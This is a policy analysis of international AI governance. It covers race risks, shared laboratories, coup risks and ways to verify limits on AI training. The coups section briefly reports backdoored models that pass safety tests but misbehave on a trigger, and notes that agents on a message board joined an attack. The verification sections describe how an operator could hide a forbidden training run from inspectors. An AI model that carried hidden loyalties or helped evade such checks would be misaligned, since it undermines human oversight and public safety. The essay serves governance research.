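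The race could also end in war. One danger is the fear of a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues also worry that faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that feared losing its nuclear forces might let a machine order their launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate after its leaders had died. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China waiting while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or losing a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. Rendall and colleagues call this "a tall order".

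Their third danger is that nobody would control the winning system. A racing country is reluctant to spend time on careful safety work, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. If several countries are close to building superintelligence and disagree about whether it is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone whether it gets built. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

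This danger especially weakens the safety argument for seeking a lead. A lead helps only if the leader is willing to use it for caution, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies sometimes will, though for weeks rather than years. Hatz describes a mathematical model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. This supports Aschenbrenner's preference for a comfortable lead, but a lead large enough to remove the pressure to cut corners is also the most likely to frighten a rival into attacking. The leader can avoid this trade-off by sharing its safety work with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

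### Whether China is racing

Much of the case for racing depends on the belief that China will race anyway. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues cite, found that American sources had almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed several signs that states were not racing. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights, although a country seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give its best models away.

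Chinese policy also emphasizes using AI more than building superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Planned spending is consistent with this emphasis. In 2025, Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, less than a tenth of what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026 alone.

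Some evidence, however, suggests that China does not intend to stay behind. DeepSeek's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate aim. The alleged distillation campaigns, the push to make advanced chips and the military use of American models' answers are further evidence of this intent.

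A country trying to catch up in an important industry would probably do most of this whether or not it wanted a decisive strategic advantage. But China's apparent restraint is ambiguous too. Its developers spend less partly because they cannot buy enough chips, and publishing model weights is a sensible way for a developer that is behind to win users. A government that wanted to race but lacked the means might behave much as China does now. A state-run project that took over a large share of the country's chips and stopped publishing its best models would be clearer evidence of a race.

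The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum drew up their list, Washington has begun to control foreign access to the most capable American models. Chinese officials looking for signs of a race would find more in American policy in late 2026 than a year earlier. If they responded with a secret national project of their own, the belief that China was bound to race would have helped cause it to do so.

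## Proposals for sharing and checking concentrated power

A leading country can promise not to dominate its rivals, but those rivals would have less to fear if it were not the only one with the technology. Amodei, who leads one of the companies developing it, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few hands, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Some proposals would share ownership of the strongest models, while others would share only access, profits or the chips needed to run them.

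| Proposal | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory, Intelsat model | Member states and investors | Shareholders | The United States, with allied consent on major questions | Countries that keep training their own frontier models |
| Joint laboratory, CERN model | A European public body | The EU, member states and industry | Member states | The United States and China, at least at first |
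| Benefit sharing | The builders, with small stakes for others | The builders | Mostly the builders | Countries that refuse to stop building |
| Middle-power coalition | Participating states and companies | The same, partly through public purchasing | A large majority of members | Countries that contribute nothing |
| Open release | Anyone can hold a copy | The developer | The developer, then each user | People without enough chips |
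| Public computing | Governments and private partners | Taxpayers and investors | The body that allocates computing time | Applicants it turns down |

### Joint international laboratories

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Countries voted in proportion to their use of the system, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. (On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock.)

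Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. In 2001, with competition growing and the Cold War over, the members privatised the organisation.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine countries found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier AI models outside the project and hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the rules,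 and governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as what aims to give the models or whether to release their weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block such a decision.

The other founders would also need protection against the American government taking over the project, since half the data centres would be on its territory. Forethought proposes giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. It is unclear how well this would work, because a data centre has to unlock a model to run it, and a government that seized a working site might capture the model before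 anyone used a kill switch. If each founder could use the switches alone, one unhappy founder could also stop the project.

China is a bigger difficulty. Forethought assumes that Washington would reject China as a founder, but its plan would invite China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. The Soviet rival to Intelsat stayed tiny, whereas China's models are only months behind the American ones. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses. If China stayed outside, it might fear such a lead. Forethought only tentatively considers the plan feasible and desirable.

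CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for sharing research rather than leaving it to a commercial monopoly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, whose first members would be EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The laboratory could do valuable safety research, but it would struggle to build frontier models because its annual budget would be only about 2 per cent of what the four largest American spenders planned for 2026.

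Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists conditions that a European network of AI laboratories considers essential to CERN's success, including a treaty and stable, long-term, purely public funding. The proposed laboratory would instead take money from industry and use an existing EU legal form. CERN also publishes its results, which a laboratory with dangerous models could not always do. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

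### Access and benefits for countries that do not build

Most countries would never own much of such a project. Under Forethought's proposal, a country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

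Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be split equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, a country of 50 million would own:

5% / 190 + 5% × (50 million / 8 billion) ≈ 0.058%

If the project paid its shareholders $1 trillion a year, that country would receive about $580 million, or less than $12 a person. This would be useful income for a poor country but little compensation if foreign AI displaced its main industries. Access and the promise about sovereignty would matter more than the money.

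The bargain has the weakness Fearon identified in promises between states. Countries would give up building now in return for benefits later, when the builders might no longer need their cooperation. The American order of June 2026 also showed how quickly access can stop.

The nuclear industry has a partial answer to this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries cut off from other suppliers for political reasons. An AI equivalent might be a copy of a model kept in a neutral country, with enough chips to run it. But the copy would be out of date within months unless its developers kept updating it, and it would give thieves another target.

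### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries that do not trust such promises could bargain together. Forethought lists threats they could make to push the United States into a joint project, such as withholding ASML's machines, supplying China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. A Forethought newsletter essay suggests that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China, rather than threaten it, and ask for influence in return.

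Threats to withhold equipment would work as slowly as bans on chip sales. The United States could retaliate faster by restricting cloud services, and it claims authority over some foreign equipment that uses American technology. The threat is therefore more useful in long negotiations than in a crisis.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these supplies as weapons at all. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what needs scale, such as computing power and large training runs, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and major spending would need a large majority so that no single country could dominate or block it. Companies could train shared models on factory data without the raw data leaving the factory.

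The coalition's strongest asset may be its purchasing power. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products would be worth €20 billion a year. Firm orders would also let companies borrow against future revenue, as Airbus did.

Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had many members but little capital and no one responsible for a product. A coalition of governments that each wanted the data centres and jobs at home could fail the same way. The coalition would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes can provide only tens of billions. Even Noetra, the Japanese venture that Brookings suggests building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

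Washington might also object. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, warned partners in Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. Because the coalition would focus on industrial AI, its members would still depend on others for the latest models if a wave of cyberattacks hit.

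### Open release and public computing

Developers can release models openly without a treaty. Xinhua reported that Delangue called at the Security Council for more use of open-source AI tools to spread capabilities and control. Despite its effects on safeguards, open release is a real check on suppliers because nobody can recall published weights.

Releasing models openly is a weaker check on whoever has the most chips. A company with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of an open model as a ministry with a thousand chips. Developers also choose which models to release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that companies have a growing incentive to keep models that speed up AI research for themselves. The models that confer the most power may therefore be unavailable outside the companies that built them.

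Publicly owned computing power would help with the shortage of chips. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI, to be funded with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. According to Brookings, the original ambition was €20 billion of public money, and the first sites should open around mid-2028. Public owners could reserve time for universities, safety researchers and small companies. But if private investors provided two-thirds of the money, they would probably want to sell most of the capacity.

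### Seizing power at home

Sharing AI between countries would not protect citizens from a company or government that used it to seize power at home. Rulers normally depend on soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep networks running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

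*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check on power by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. Suppose a coup depends on 20 commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is about 1 per cent (0.8^20). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33 per cent (0.8^5). Real commanders influence one another, so the true odds would differ, but AI could also make decisions more alike. In July, most of the OpenAI agents on the shared message board joined the same attack.

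Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or a company's leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
- Someone secretly trains a loyalty into a model that others then rely on.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. AI Frontiers cites research from 2024 in which models passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. If a model with a hidden loyalty helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Replacing soldiers is further off because it would take large numbers of capable robots, but a group with exclusive access to a powerful hacking model might not have to wait for them.

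The proposed safeguards address each route. Developers could train models to obey the law rather than any one leader, and to refuse to help with a coup. Independent inspectors could check the models for hidden loyalties. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could have capable AI of their own, so that no one group has a monopoly on it.

Retraining can remove a model's refusals, so any retraining would need approval from several people who do not answer to the same leader. Inspectors might miss a model's hidden loyalty if it appears only in rare conditions. A military system that refuses unlawful orders has to recognise them, which is hard when a president declares an emergency and the courts have not yet ruled on it.

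A domestic seizure of power would matter to other countries because the new rulers could inherit a nuclear arsenal and the world's strongest AI without a legislature or a reluctant army to restrain them. They could also drop promises that foreign governments had relied on. For example, Congress could not enforce a rule against AI first strikes if it had lost its power. Even a failed attempt might be dangerous, because rivals would not know who controlled the weapons, and a neighbour might intervene to support one side.

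A joint project could reduce this danger, because each member would want protection against the others. But Forethought acknowledges that a single project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### Why a few developers may be easier to govern

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that concentration also has an advantage, because governments don't need a huge increase in their own capacity to oversee a few frontier developers. Ball proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer. In return, these developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. The private bodies could also pass safety information between companies.

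Having only a few developers also makes coordination easier. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they test one another's models, share incident reports, pool computing power for safety work and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The agreement to pause is the most legally difficult, because American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of others case by case.

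On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow improvements to their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one.

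Officials in Washington have shown little sympathy for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity in asking for both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

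Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

Guidance might be enough for sharing test results and incident reports, since such sharing need not limit what companies sell. For a joint slowdown, a law requiring every developer to wait would be safer, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a pact among themselves. The law would also cover a developer that refused to join.

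Delangue disputed that concentration makes AI safer. The "asymmetry" he described to the Security Council also separates the handful of companies and countries that have powerful AI from all the others. His company hosts open models and would benefit if more developers published them, but the point does not depend on his motives. A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five hundred, but five very rich companies may also influence the regulator more easily.

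### Restricting access or spreading it

Restricting access limits misuse but concentrates power, while spreading it does the reverse. Suppose *n* independent groups have a model. Each has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and the chance that one group comes to dominate the others is 20 per cent divided by *n*:

| Groups with the model | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Chance of domination | Chance of either |
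|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 45 | 0.45% | 0.44% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.02% | 9.5% |

The total risk is lowest at about:

*n* = √(0.2 / 0.0001) ≈ 45

These figures are invented, and real groups differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but the example shows why the right amount of sharing depends on the ability being shared. If misuse were 100 times less likely, as it might be for a model that helps with medicine but not with viruses, the best number would be ten times higher. The best number would be much lower for a model that could help design a pandemic virus.

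One way to reduce the trade-off is to give every government's defenders the kind of early access that Project Glasswing gave selected organisations. AI Frontiers calls the time before public release an "adaptation buffer". But many intelligence agencies both defend networks and attack them, so a model given to all governments' defenders would also reach their hackers. A trusted organisation could instead run the model and send out only the repairs. This would work well for open-source software, whose code is already public, but governments would be much less willing to hand over the code that runs their power grids.

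Delayed open release would eventually give everyone access while limiting how long a developer could keep its advantage. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that publishes each model after six months keeps an efficiency lead of about 2.4-fold, compared with 36-fold if it waits two years. Extra chips would add to either lead. A fixed delay works better for software flaws, which defenders can repair, than for biological weapons, against which there may still be no adequate defence when the model is released. Release could instead depend on progress in defence, but a developer that wanted to keep its model secret could then keep arguing that defences were inadequate.

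Governments could also spread control over a model without spreading copies of it. A law could keep the number of users small to reduce the risk of misuse. To guard against domination by the few people who decide what the model does, it could also require several independent bodies to approve retraining or military use. Forethought's plan to split the weights among countries applies the same idea internationally. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can observe and report but cannot block a decision.

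Shared control would slow decisions, and members could use their vetoes to extract favours. Leaders would be most tempted to suspend the approval requirement in an emergency, when someone planning a coup would also most want it removed.

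## Agreements between rival states and how compliance could be checked

Rival governments are unlikely to share control of their strongest models soon, but they could agree on limits for the models each builds. An agreement would have to leave both sides better off, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Checking is unusually hard with AI because a model is only a file of numbers, and a hospital and an army can use the same chips.

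### What an agreement might cover

| Subject | What each government would promise | What the others would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uses | Not to use AI for certain purposes, such as ordering a nuclear launch | Military systems and laboratories |
| Testing standards | To test models in an agreed way before using them | Test records and, ideally, the models |
| Limits on training | Not to train a model with more than a set amount of computing | How many AI chips exist and what they are doing |
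| A halt to superintelligence | Not to build AI far more capable than people | Chips, their use and the work of researchers |

The commitments that states can make most easily are often the hardest to check. Presidents Biden and Xi could endorse human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 because neither had to let inspectors into a command centre. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would be similarly easy to agree to and hard to check. A limit on AI training would require governments to give up something they want, but it would be easier to check because training takes thousands of chips, which have to be made, shipped, housed and cooled.

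The most ambitious proposals would stop the race to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio was among those who signed. A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and research that makes training more efficient. The coalition would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for this does not exist.

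### Four institutional models

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency could count chips, visit data centres and report violations. But the IAEA does most of its work in countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to inspect the strongest states most closely, which the IAEA has never done.

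Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the international body would check whether its rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short.

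Certification would keep most company secrets with the national regulator. It would also give small countries a reason to join, since they would lose trade by staying out. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either, and a regulator has little power over a secret project run by its own government. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover the systems that rivals fear most.

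A scientific panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but it does not check compliance. A common account could help when governments disagree because they judge the same evidence differently, a problem that a deal to exchange secrets would not resolve. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with a mandate that excludes military AI. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has already reported on the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

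The United States and China could also make a bilateral deal. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190, and these two control most of the computing power. Other states would resent rules they had no part in writing, but they might still join later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most countries eventually signed the treaty. A bilateral deal on AI would need to include more countries fairly quickly, because cheaper training will let many more of them build systems with today's capabilities.

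### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from that history to AI. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and both have a physical bottleneck. Several of the works compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, which a country must obtain before it can build a bomb and which others can try to track.

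The critics Hatz cites point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do most of the work on AI, experts disagree about its dangers, and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the analogy fails, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

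The most instructive failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

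A limit on AI training could run into the same trouble. Freezing each country at its present level would require China to stay behind, while letting China catch up before the limit took effect would require the United States to give up its lead. Both would find it easier to accept a cap at a level neither has reached, but such a cap would restrain nobody at first. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that an agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI means.

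The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on the quantities inspectors must look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and physics keeps that amount from falling much. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold a year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, inspectors who started by looking for 25 kilograms would have to look for 0.7 kilograms two years later.

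### What a limit on computing can hold back

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does this many in 90 days:

4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts. The table shows what the same result would take later, if efficiency improves sixfold a year and the chips stay the same:

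| Years later | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts needs its own substation and large cooling equipment. Nine hundred chips would fit in part of an ordinary data centre and draw about as much power as a hospital. A developer willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need about 220 chips. Faster chips would reduce all these numbers.

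A treaty with a fixed limit would therefore permit more capable models every year. To keep the permitted capability constant, its members would have to lower the limit to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Inspectors would soon have to watch universities and medium-sized companies. This is why Scher and colleagues set their limit so low and included research in their ban. But a few people can work out a better training method on a small number of chips and memorize it.

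A fixed limit on computing can still slow progress at the frontier. It would cut the combined yearly improvement from about 30-fold to the sixfold gain from better methods, so a year's progress would take about 1.9 years (ln(30) / ln(6)). The delay could be longer, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on all the chips a country uses for AI development would therefore probably achieve more than a cap on single training runs, which would leave developers free to use spare chips to improve efficiency. A treaty based on computing is mainly a way to gain several years, during which its members would have to agree on something that lasts longer.

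### How good the checks would have to be

A government deciding whether to cheat will compare what it could gain with what it could lose. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *P* the penalty if others find out in time, and *d* the probability that they do. Cheating does not pay if:

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *P*)

A 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from it equals the penalty, but the chance must be 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty. Modest checks could therefore support an agreement on testing standards. A halt to developing superintelligence would need very reliable checks, because a government that expected superintelligence to bring it global dominance would accept almost any risk of sanctions.

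Detection also has to come early. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of the most dangerous nuclear material within about a month, roughly the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. In the example above, monitors would have to detect the violation, and the other governments would have to decide what to do, within 90 days of the start of the run.

### Counting chips

The simplest check is a register of every advanced AI chip, starting at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres that exempts consumer graphics chips. Monitors could count new advanced chips fairly reliably because so few factories make them.

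Inspectors would then check that randomly chosen chips were where their owners said. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them. Checking 100 chips would reveal at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. If the country had moved only 900, inspectors would have the same chance if they checked about 3,600 chips, which is still a manageable number.

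Chips that never entered the register are a much bigger problem. Companies have already bought millions of them, and there is no international record of where they went. The best estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. A state could also build a secret chip factory, although China's long effort to make its own lithography machines suggests how difficult that is.

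No international register of AI chips exists. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Owners can choose not to install the software, and it would not work on a chip with no outside connection.

### Satellites and electricity

States can already look for large data centres from outside. Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can detect heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest sites partly from commercial satellite images. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance with their 1972 agreements on nuclear missiles, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They chose to limit missile launchers partly because they could count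 these by satellite.

In satellite images, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a shopping website. Electricity records are slightly more revealing, because training draws fairly steady power for weeks, while customer demand varies with the time of day. An operator could hide this pattern by running other work at the same site, dividing the chips among several sites, or generating its own electricity. Satellite images and power records are therefore useful for choosing which sites to inspect, but they will become less useful as the sites needed for training shrink.

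### Inspections and records of what chips computed

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and look at how they are connected. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links. A site with only slow links between small groups of chips is badly suited to such training, though well suited to running trained models for customers. Methods for training over slower connections are improving, so inspectors could not rely on this difference indefinitely.

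They would also need to know what the chips had been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this without watching every calculation:

1. At intervals during training, each chip stores a short code calculated from the model's current weights. Any change to the weights would change the code.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data and the settings.
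3. Inspectors collect the codes from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer shows which part of the record each code belongs to, and inspectors repeat some of the steps to see whether they produce the same weights.

Anyone faking a record would need one that actually led to the stored codes, which should be extremely difficult to find. It would be easier to cheat by using chips that store no codes, so the method depends on a good register of chips. Post-training also complicates checking, because a model that learns by attempting tasks spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers.

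Repeating the steps requires access to data and weights that companies and governments want to protect. The work could take place on computers that both sides had examined and that could send out only a verdict. Nobody has built such a system for an international agreement.

Governments may hesitate to demand inspections even when a treaty allows them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No member has ever done so, perhaps because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections would avoid this problem because they involve no accusation.

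### Tamper-resistant hardware

Chips could also do some of the checking themselves. Aarne and Petrie describe a "guarantee processor", a small second chip that would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case. It could report what the AI chip had computed or stop that chip from breaking an agreed rule, and it would disable the device if someone tried to open the case.

Rivals would have to trust the design of the security chip. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in a random number generator that became an American standard in 2006, so China would have good reason to suspect an American chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back-door" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any back doors. The two sides could design the security processor jointly and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each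 bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie would have international staff on site and would subject about one finished device in 1,000 to detailed tests. If a state had tampered with *n* devices, the chance that the sample included at least one is:

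1 − 0.999^*n*

If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of catching at least one at the factory would be 63 per cent. For 32,000 devices, detection would be practically certain, and for the 900 chips that would be enough for a large training run after two years, the chance would be 59 per cent. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of catching that one device at the factory is 0.1 per cent. The hardware would therefore protect a limit on large training runs much better than it would protect a model's weights.

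Security chips and tamper-resistant cases already exist for commercial uses, but Aarne and Petrie think many are too weak to withstand a hostile government. A full system would take years to develop and more years to replace the chips already in use. Whoever controlled the rules on the guarantee processors could also abuse that control by switching off another country's AI, so Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules.

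### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as an order to train a forbidden model or to falsify records. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons programme. An Iranian exile group publicly exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. An agreement could protect people who report violations and offer them asylum.

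Large projects are harder to keep secret. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. With 20 people it falls to less than 10 per cent. AI makes secrecy easier by taking over research that used to require a large staff. Fear also discourages reporting, and an engineer who reports a violation in an authoritarian state takes a much greater risk than one in California. Relying on insiders to report violations would therefore probably work better against the United States than against China.

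Intelligence agencies already look for secret AI projects and would continue to under a treaty. Their evidence is hard to use in public because revealing it may expose a source. It can also be badly misleading, as the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed.

Several detection methods together might be enough to deter cheating, though no single one would be. Suppose a register has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation, satellites 30 per cent and whistleblowers 40 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 79 per cent. That would deter a government whose gain from cheating was less than about 3.8 times the penalty. The methods are not fully independent, however, because a small site with smuggled chips and a few loyal staff could escape all three.

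Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that most of the necessary technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their confidence seems reasonable for projects that use tens of thousands of chips. But if present trends continue, smaller projects would also matter by the time checks that take five years to develop were ready, which is an argument for starting the engineering before there is a treaty.

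### The Security Council debate

Diplomacy is much less advanced than these designs. The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023. The Chinese delegate compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", and the American delegate objected to the use of AI for censorship and repression (Reuters, *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, 2023). The United States convened another meeting in December 2024 (United Nations transcript). A year later, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

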